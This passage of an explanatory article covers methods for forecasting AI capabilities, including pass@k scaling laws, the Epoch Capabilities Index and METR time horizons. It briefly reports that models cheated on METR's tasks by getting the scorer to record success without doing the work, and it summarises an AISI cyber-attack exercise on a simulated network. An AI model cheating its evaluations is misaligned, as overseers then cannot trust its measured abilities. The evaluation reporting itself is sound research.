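OpenAI made its prediction in advance and extrapolated a long way, so this is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the method excludes the cases that most worried the critics. If every small model can already solve a problem occasionally, the larger model is only becoming more reliable at solving it. OpenAI also says that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and reports a task on which earlier models got worse as they grew but GPT-4 did well.

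Even a perfect forecast of the average log pass rate would not determine the average pass rate. A geometric mean of 10% could mean that a model solves every problem 10% of the time, or that it always solves half of the problems and solves the other half 1% of the time, which gives an average pass rate of about 50%. Grouping problems by difficulty reduces this ambiguity because pass rates within a group are more alike.

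Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reversed the order and took the logarithm of the average score, so a problem that a model never solves counts as zero. Their formula is −log Q = A·C^(−α), where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing gives zero. On 12 benchmarks, they forecast the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any in the fit. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. They argue that this direct method is more accurate than the two-step one, in which the errors of both steps compound. However, they fitted it only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it cannot predict when a score will rise above chance.

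### Signal, noise and a metric that is easy to predict

A metric can be easy to forecast without being informative about the score that people care about. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared benchmarks' usual scores with bits per byte of the correct answer, using three measures:

- **Signal-to-noise ratio.** The signal is the largest difference between any two models of similar compute, divided by their average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, also divided by their average.
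- **Decision accuracy.** Researchers train small and large models on the same set of alternative training datasets. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of datasets that the small and large models rank in the same order. Random rankings would give 50%.
- **Forecast error.** This is the difference between the predicted and true result for a large model, as a percentage of the true result.

For decision accuracy, they used models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with a billion parameters, trained on 25 datasets. For forecast error, they used models with up to about a billion parameters to predict one with 13 billion. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for the usual score and the second for bits per byte.

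| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 / 35.9 | 89% / 92% | 4.3% / 0.4% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 / 14.9 | 74% / 95% | 1.4% / 1.0% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 / 29.0 | 60% / 62% | 7.6% / 27.8% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 / 7.0 | 46% / 77% | 38.6% / 5.9% |
| MATH | 1.9 / 88.6 | 51% / 90% | 11.9% / 1.9% |
| MBPP | 2.0 / 41.8 | 68% / 95% | 23.6% / 1.0% |

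Bits per byte gave higher decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks and a lower forecast error on 73%. The gains were largest on mathematics and programming, where the small models could solve almost nothing. Choosing a dataset for MATH or GSM8K by the usual score was no better than chance.

But Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same metric at both sizes. The 90% for MATH means that the small models' bits per byte usually predicted which dataset would give the large models better bits per byte. It doesn't measure how often the datasets with the best bits per byte also gave the most correct answers. Average sentence length might also rank datasets in the same order at both sizes, but it would be a poor way to choose a dataset for mathematics.

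The forecast errors are also hard to compare between metrics. A forecast of no change is off by about 3% if bits per byte falls from 0.62 to 0.60, but by 90% if accuracy rises from 5% to 50%. Part of the advantage of bits per byte may be that it changes less.

The results are most useful to a developer who has to choose between training datasets when differences in the usual task score are only noise. To tell whether the chosen dataset also improves that score, the developer still needs a reliable relationship between the smooth measure and the score.

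### The probability of wrong options

On multiple-choice tests, that relationship depends on the wrong options as well as the correct one. Schaeffer and other researchers argued in 2024 that this is a main reason scores had been hard to predict. As *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises their argument, scoring a model by its most probable option weakens the link between loss and score.

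Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30, one wrong option 0.50 and the other two 0.10 each. If a larger model raises the correct option to 0.40 by taking probability only from the two unlikely options, its loss is lower but its answer is still wrong.

To forecast the score, a developer would have to predict how the probability of the most likely wrong option changes on each question. The average loss on correct answers does not measure that probability. Correct and wrong options can also become more probable together, as they did for LaMDA.

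### Many attempts at each problem

Free-form tasks such as mathematics problems have no list of options, so a tester can estimate how often the model succeeds from repeated attempts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. They used eight sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with several checkpoints of each, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. For each k, they fitted the formula

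−log(pass@k) = E_k + A_k·C^(−α_k)

where pass@k is the average over all problems.

The number of attempts, k, changed the shape of the curve even for the same models on the same problems. On GSM8K, raising k from 1 to 10,000 raised the exponent from 0.12 to 0.38 and lowered E_k from about 2 to zero. By the formula, ten times as much compute removes 24% of the gap to E_k with one attempt and 58% with 10,000. The formula also predicts that the one-attempt curve will level off at e^(−2), or about 14% of problems solved, however much compute the developer adds, while the 10,000-attempt curve has no ceiling below 100%.

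The plateau is not a limit on what language models can do. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, although OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in the model's training data.

A large k makes rare successes visible. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.01% but a pass@10,000 of 63%. But measuring pass@10,000 requires generating and checking at least 10,000 answers per problem. Calculating pass@k from average accuracy would take fewer answers, but *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) explains why this overestimates it. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 20% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average accuracy is 10%, which would give a pass@10 of 65%. The true figure is 45%, because more attempts don't help with problems that the model never solves.

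Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict pass@k from the probability that a model gives to the benchmark's own reference solutions. They tested each method by forecasting the performance of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less. On GSM8K, the constants in the compute formula became stable only when the fit included models within about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of the target's compute. A formula that used the number of parameters and training tokens separately behaved similarly. The constants in the formula based on reference solutions were already stable when the largest model in the fit used five orders of magnitude less compute than the target.

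This stability did not clearly improve forecasts. All the formulas were about equally accurate, though the one based on reference solutions was slightly more accurate for small k and slightly less accurate for large k. Stable constants show only that adding larger models hardly changes the fit, which can also be true of a formula that is slightly wrong everywhere. The stability may not extend to other benchmarks either. On MATH, the reference-solution formula's exponent was stable over only two orders of magnitude, compared with three for the compute formula's.

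To use the formula, a developer also needs the probability that the target model assigns to the reference solutions. If the model does not exist yet, the developer has to forecast that probability from compute. This is the first step of the two-step method, and it introduces the same errors here.

### How often the relationship is smooth

The methods above assume that scores follow some regular curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often this is true by plotting scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study against loss on general text. Only 18, or 39%, improved along a predictable line. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

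The 39% applies only to the relationships Lourie and colleagues looked for, which become a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task with a sudden breakthrough might still follow an S-curve, though a forecaster would have trouble fitting the curve before the rise. Loss on the correct answers might also have given more regular results than loss on general text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that none of the 46 tasks required free-form answers.

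Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion about which training dataset is better. They scored the same models' answers on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and compared the scores at equal loss. One dataset seemed better when they measured loss on web pages, but the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

The results also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction as loss fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. One study seemed to show no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only because its models had very similar losses.

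Averaging over tasks can give a good forecast even if some tasks are irregular. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applied the two-step method separately to 17 tasks, averaged the predicted scores and rescaled the result to estimate the score on a 22-task suite. The forecast for a larger model was 0.3837, and the observed score was 0.3865. But the researchers had selected the 17 tasks beforehand, and errors on individual tasks can cancel out in an average. Such a forecast may be enough to compare two network designs, but it gives little information about which additional tasks the larger model will be able to solve.

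### Hints for models that score zero

In 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues tried a different way to get information from models that fail every problem: they made the benchmark easier in small steps and measured how much help each model needed. In one version, they showed the model the beginning of a worked solution. In another, they showed the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, they mixed the model's scores for each possible next token with those of a stronger "teacher" model that had seen the solution.

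The amount of help, H, gives the forecaster a second variable besides compute. Leaving out the constants that set its upper and lower limits, their formula is

accuracy = σ(β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃)

where σ is the standard S-curve. In this formula, a given amount of help is worth a fixed multiple of compute. Small models that score zero alone can score well with help, so a researcher can estimate the constants from them and then set H to zero to forecast a larger model without help.

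Without hints, the Delphi models scored close to zero on GSM8K up to about 10²² FLOPs. When van Adrichem and colleagues showed them solutions with half of the words hidden, every model of at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%. They used the teacher method on models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to forecast the score of the largest model, which had a thousand times as much compute. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while an S-curve fitted to the same smaller models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low.

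They also combined the two methods that need no teacher and tested them on several families of post-trained models, using competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Across all the model families and benchmarks they compared, including Delphi, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

A smooth measure is useful for forecasting only if it distinguishes between models that all score zero on the original test, and some ways of making a test easier don't do this. Suppose the tester gives the model credit for the right answer with probability H, whatever the model answers. A model with accuracy q then scores H + (1 − H)q. This score rises smoothly with H but contains no new information. All models with q = 0 get the same score at every H, although some may be much closer to solving the problems than others.

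Random variation between training runs can still make these forecasts inaccurate. The Delphi forecasts had an average error of 3.3 points when based on averages of several training runs for most sizes, but 10.2 points when based on one run per size. Most developers can afford only one series of models, which may be too noisy for this method.

Models that score close to zero may also have no single correct order. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven such models on Humanity's Last Exam by average success rate and by pass@k. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.62 for k = 5 and 0.05 for k = 50. Ranking the models by their loss on the reference solutions was no better than chance (τ = −0.05), though it did somewhat better on competition mathematics (τ = 0.33).

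### Has the demand for predictions been met?

Forecasters can now predict some scores well enough to be useful, if the benchmark already exists and the larger model is trained like the smaller ones. The best evidence comes from the forecasts of GPT-4's pass rates and Delphi's loss, which the developers registered before they knew the results. In most of the other tests, researchers already had the larger model's score when they chose a formula. The open tests of 2026 also still use models far less capable than the best ones. Delphi's largest model solved only a quarter of the problems in GSM8K, years after GPT-4 had solved nearly all of them.

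A change in training methods can make a forecast based on compute inaccurate. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores that post-trained models typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. These limits were mostly stable from one generation of models to the next, but in mathematical reasoning they kept rising. A forecast based on the older models would therefore have underestimated the newer models' scores in mathematical reasoning.

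Gwern's imaginary interviewer asked at what score a model could hack computers. A developer could now try to estimate this by building a set of hacking tasks with worked solutions and measuring how much help small models need. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for AI agents, in which the tester replays part of a successful attempt and lets the model finish, but they have not tried it. The interviewer also asked which ability would appear next. None of these methods can predict that, because someone must first choose the task and, for most of them, supply a correct solution.

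## Capability indices and time horizons

A benchmark can track progress only while models score between its floor and its ceiling. Leading models now pass through that range so quickly that any one benchmark covers only a short part of their history. Two measures with longer ranges have largely replaced single benchmarks for tracking progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A graph of the ECI looks like a straight line with a bend, while a graph of time horizons over the same years rises exponentially.

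### Joining benchmarks into one index

The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and works much like Elo ratings, except that models play against benchmarks instead of one another. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them to the model's expected score:

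expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

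Two models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models connect them. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 88%. With a slope of 0.1, B is 20 points ahead of A. On a newer, harder benchmark with the same slope, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is 20 points ahead of B and 40 ahead of A. Nobody knows the slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities and difficulties, and reports a 90% interval for each model's capability.

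The connection is weak where the linking model scores close to 0% or 100%. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, and a rise from 97% to 98% corresponds to about 4. A few faulty questions could therefore greatly change the estimated capability of a model that scores near 100%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

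The formula doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the scale. Predicted scores stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability* notes that an earlier version put GPT-5 at 2.7. So it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

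### What does a ten-point gain mean?

Under the formula, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds on a benchmark (the score divided by its distance from 100%) by the same factor wherever on the scale the model starts. The factor is about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI. This is one way to understand the claim in Epoch AI's *FAQ* that the scale is linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not change linearly with the index.

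Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the assumed S-curve. The logistic curve treats climbs from 27% to 50%, 50% to 73%, and 73% to 88% as equal gains in capability. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well and would space the models differently. The method also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

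He considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in practice. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranking, so a different curve would change small gaps more than the overall picture. But an apparent change in the rate of progress depends on the spacing between scores, so it deserves a closer look.

Epoch AI reported such a change in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Using data up to December 2025, it found that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index therefore shows one acceleration followed by steady progress.

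A stretched scale can shrink or reverse that acceleration. In a hypothetical example with similar rates, the index rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15 points a year.

| Year | Index | Square root of (index − 100) | Natural log of (index − 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 3.16 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 118 | 4.24 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 126 | 5.10 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 141 | 6.40 | 3.71 |
| 4 | 156 | 7.48 | 4.03 |
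| Later rate ÷ earlier rate | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

All three columns rank the models identically, yet progress nearly doubles its pace in one and slows down in another.

However, no smooth rescaling can remove a sharp bend. The index has the same value just before and just after the bend, so rescaling multiplies both rates by the same factor. In the example, the index rises by 8 points a year just before year 2 and 15 just after, and the ratio of the two rates is 1.9 on all three scales. Researchers would need many models released close to the bend to measure this ratio. Epoch AI's figure compares longer periods, over which a change of pace is hard to separate from uneven spacing.

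New benchmarks could also produce a bend in the trend at a particular date. Lewis argues that designers choose questions that distinguish between current models, so the tests change along with the models they measure. Statistical methods can separate changes in the tests from changes in the models only by relying on the shared S-curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its method reliably detected a twofold speedup within two to three months in simulated data. This suggests that noise in the data need not hide such a speedup, but a simulation cannot establish that the spacing between real models' scores is right.

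### Measuring ability in human working time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) tied the scale to something outside AI, the time people take to complete a task. It timed people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026. Typically, about four software engineers attempt each of the 228 tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's human time, t. For the 29% of tasks without usable measurements, METR used an expert's estimate. The AI attempts each task several times on its own, and a program checks whether it succeeded.

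For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log2 t

Here p is the chance of success, and a and b are constants, with b positive. The higher a is, the more capable the AI, and b determines how much harder a task gets when its length doubles. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. Solving the formula gives

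50% horizon = 2^(a/b)

80% horizon = 2^((a − log 4)/b)

This is almost the ECI's formula, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a difficulty inferred from AI scores. If b is constant and a rises by a fixed amount each year, the horizon multiplies by a fixed factor each year. Linear growth on a scale like the ECI's therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, measured in hours. The fit does not use release dates, so the data could have shown a different trend.

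A model's two horizons can be far apart. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's calculation of both horizons ignores how long the AI spends working.

### Doubling times and their corrections

The doubling time depends on the starting date and the set of tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) compared its original tasks with the revised set.

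| Models released | Doubling time, 170 original tasks | Doubling time, 228 revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The revised figure since 2019 uses the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.)

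The revision made progress look faster without any change to the models. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but only five of them had measured human times.

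The faster rate since 2024 may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

In March 2026, METR corrected its calculation, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress, so the correction matters little for the trend. A bigger problem is that the strongest models can do most of METR's tasks, which leaves too few failures to locate the point where success drops to 50%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely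 noisy, we really mean it." METR considers any estimate above 16 hours from these tasks unreliable.

METR's June 2026 estimate of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it scored cheating. An AI cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended. The horizon was 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. METR did not consider any of these results robust.

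In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

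### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

METR explained its interest in long tasks in a 2025 post accompanying the original paper. It wrote that AI agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step. If so, a small gain in reliability at each step can let them finish much longer tasks.

Suppose a task consists of n steps, one error ruins it, and each step succeeds with probability q. The chance of finishing is q^n, the same rule that makes exact match so demanding on long answers. To find how many steps an AI can complete with overall success rate s, we set q^n = s and solve for n:

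n = log s / log q

For s = 50% and a small error rate e = 1 − q, this number is approximately 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

| Success per step | Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

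An increase in the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible on a graph of that rate, but appears as a tenfold increase on a graph of task length. If an AI's error rate per step halved every seven months, its time horizon would double every seven months, while its success rate per step slowly approached 100%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a long task, separately from whether they know how to do it. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, the model received some of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

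### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's results, with minutes of human time in place of steps. In his model, an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, however much of it has already gone well. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

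chance of success = 0.5^(t / half-life)

One measurement is then enough to calculate the horizon at every success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. An AI with a half-life of ten hours could complete tasks of about nine minutes with 99% reliability. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data reasonably well, but he presented it as a hypothesis and noted that human success seemed to fall more slowly with task length.

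The running-total experiment gives one reason to doubt that the hazard stays constant during a task. The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes in the text made new ones more likely. Larger models had this weakness too, but it largely disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

Results on METR's tasks can depart from the constant-hazard model in the other direction. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it about three times as long. The table compares a logistic curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons with a constant hazard that has the same half-life.

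| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 79% | 93% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 40% | 25% |
| Four times | 31% | 6% |
| Ten times | 21% | 0.1% |

This comparison has its own weakness, because METR's logistic curve is also an assumption and its slope is uncertain for a single AI. Nguyen and Fithian found, as METR had, that giving all AIs the same slope predicts new results better than estimating a separate slope for each AI.

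Ordinary success rates avoid that difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents completed internal research tasks. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If the longer tasks take about twice as long on average, a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.46², or 21%, on them. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and the same calculation predicts 5% for the longer tasks.

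But a constant hazard could still hold within each kind of task. Suppose an AI has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other, easier half. It would complete 56% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life would predict 56% squared, or 31%, for the four-hour tasks. Most of the four-hour successes would come from the easier kind. Success rates on OpenAI's tasks do vary by kind. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The evidence against a single half-life for all tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence against a separate half-life for each kind.

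For someone who needs 99% reliability, the choice of model matters more than the headline horizon. The half-life model would put Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about four minutes, while the logistic curve would put it at about seven seconds, far from the task lengths where either model has much support.

### How well do the units hold up?

Time horizons are attractive mainly because hours of human work are easier to understand than ECI points. But multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes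 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's estimates of the time horizon for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, were between 5 and 9 minutes, while Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, released that December. Most of that gain is in the flat region, where a modest improvement in ability adds a lot to the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend.

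The human task times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for the small number of people who tried each task. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the times by the same factor shifts the curve without changing its slope. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, and the published data cannot rule this out.

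Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, considers a 50% success rate too low a standard, since unreliability has been the main problem with these systems. The 80% horizon partly addresses this objection. It has grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, as Witkin concedes in *Against the METR graph*, but it is much shorter. Either threshold therefore works for measuring how fast AI is improving, but the choice matters when deciding what to delegate to it.

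Witkin mainly complains that the tasks are unrealistic, and much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. He also criticises the human times for coming from a small, unrepresentative group. Timing more people would help with the sampling problem but would not make the tasks more realistic.

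Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from inside AI companies to estimate 80% horizons on real work of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's. Estimates that convert the ECI into METR's units are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are generally skilled, and an expert in the particular field might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's results for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so his horizons are rough. They are good evidence that an AI with a 16-hour horizon cannot take over just any two days of work, but weaker evidence of how fast the real horizon is growing.

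The ECI covers many kinds of test, and Epoch AI can add harder ones as models master the old ones. But it depends on the quality of other people's benchmarks, and developers can train for particular tests or publish only their best scores. Epoch AI reduces the second problem by running some tests itself and using independent results, but acknowledges that the ECI may overestimate models whose developers optimised for the benchmarks. Because the ECI is a single number, a model that is excellent in one field may also have a low score overall.

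### The same years on both scales

When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 15 points a year is three doublings, or one every 122 days. The slower rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year, is one doubling about every 230 days. METR's own estimates of the doubling time were 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. The index's linear growth and the time horizon's exponential growth are therefore largely the same trend, as Lewis argues, although horizons have grown somewhat faster since 2024 than the ratio implies.

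Linear and logarithmic scales give very different impressions of a new model. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released about three months later, at about 12 hours. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to hours, this one step would exceed all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale it is a little over one doubling, or about six ECI points at the same exchange rate.

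Both scales show an acceleration in 2024, but Lewis warns that this could be a shared artefact, since people design both kinds of test around what current models can nearly do. METR's scale is less exposed to this problem because the time humans take on a task does not depend on how AIs perform, but METR still chooses which tasks to include. The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes would affect horizons without affecting the ECI in the same way, so it cannot fully explain the acceleration on both scales.

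The scales have been harder to compare since late 2025. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with outside groups in early 2026, and the model caused alarm when METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Marcus notes that the model was close to the existing ECI trend. The two results are compatible because METR could no longer measure such a model precisely with its tasks, and the ECI had been rising steadily.

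Anthropic's variant of the ECI does show a second acceleration. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's version relies mostly on private benchmarks, and few results connect them to the public ones. hugobowne therefore warns, in the notes *Epoch AI*, against comparing its scores directly with Epoch AI's.

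Whether the curve bends also depends on which models are on the graph. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up its own development), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models could show a single step up at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. He thinks that reading fails only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which would raise its own curve without raising the best score in the field.

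According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A low starting rate would inflate the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, even if the later rate were correct. Outsiders can't check this much further because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

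## Partial credit and full completion in tests of agents

METR's time horizons give an AI credit only for tasks it finishes. When a task has dozens of dependent steps, testers can instead count the steps an agent reaches, or reduce the credit when the agent works inefficiently. These choices can lead to very different results for the same attempts.

*Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, reports both partial credit and full completion. If each attempt earns a score q between 0 and 1, partial credit is the average of q, and full completion is the share of attempts with q = 1. Suppose one agent completes 90% of the work in each of ten attempts, while another completes all of the work in nine attempts and none of it in the tenth. Both have 90% partial credit, but full completion is 0% for the first agent and 90% for the second.

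### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an exercise in which an agent attacks a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

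Mythos Preview's three finished attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps. Its other seven attempts averaged just under 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's average. About four fifths of the rise in the average therefore came from the finished attempts, so the average partly measured completion.

Ten attempts per model are too few to compare completion rates precisely. If we scattered three successes at random over the two models' twenty attempts, all three would belong to the same model about 21% of the time. But a single success shows that a model can finish.

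AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the newer version's four unfinished attempts got about as far as the earlier version's unfinished attempts, it averaged about 26 steps. The rise from the earlier version's three completions to six could be luck, since nine completions distributed at random over two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least three between the sets about 37% of the time. AISI's second exercise provides stronger evidence of improvement, because the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had finished it before.

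### Two readings of Mythos Preview

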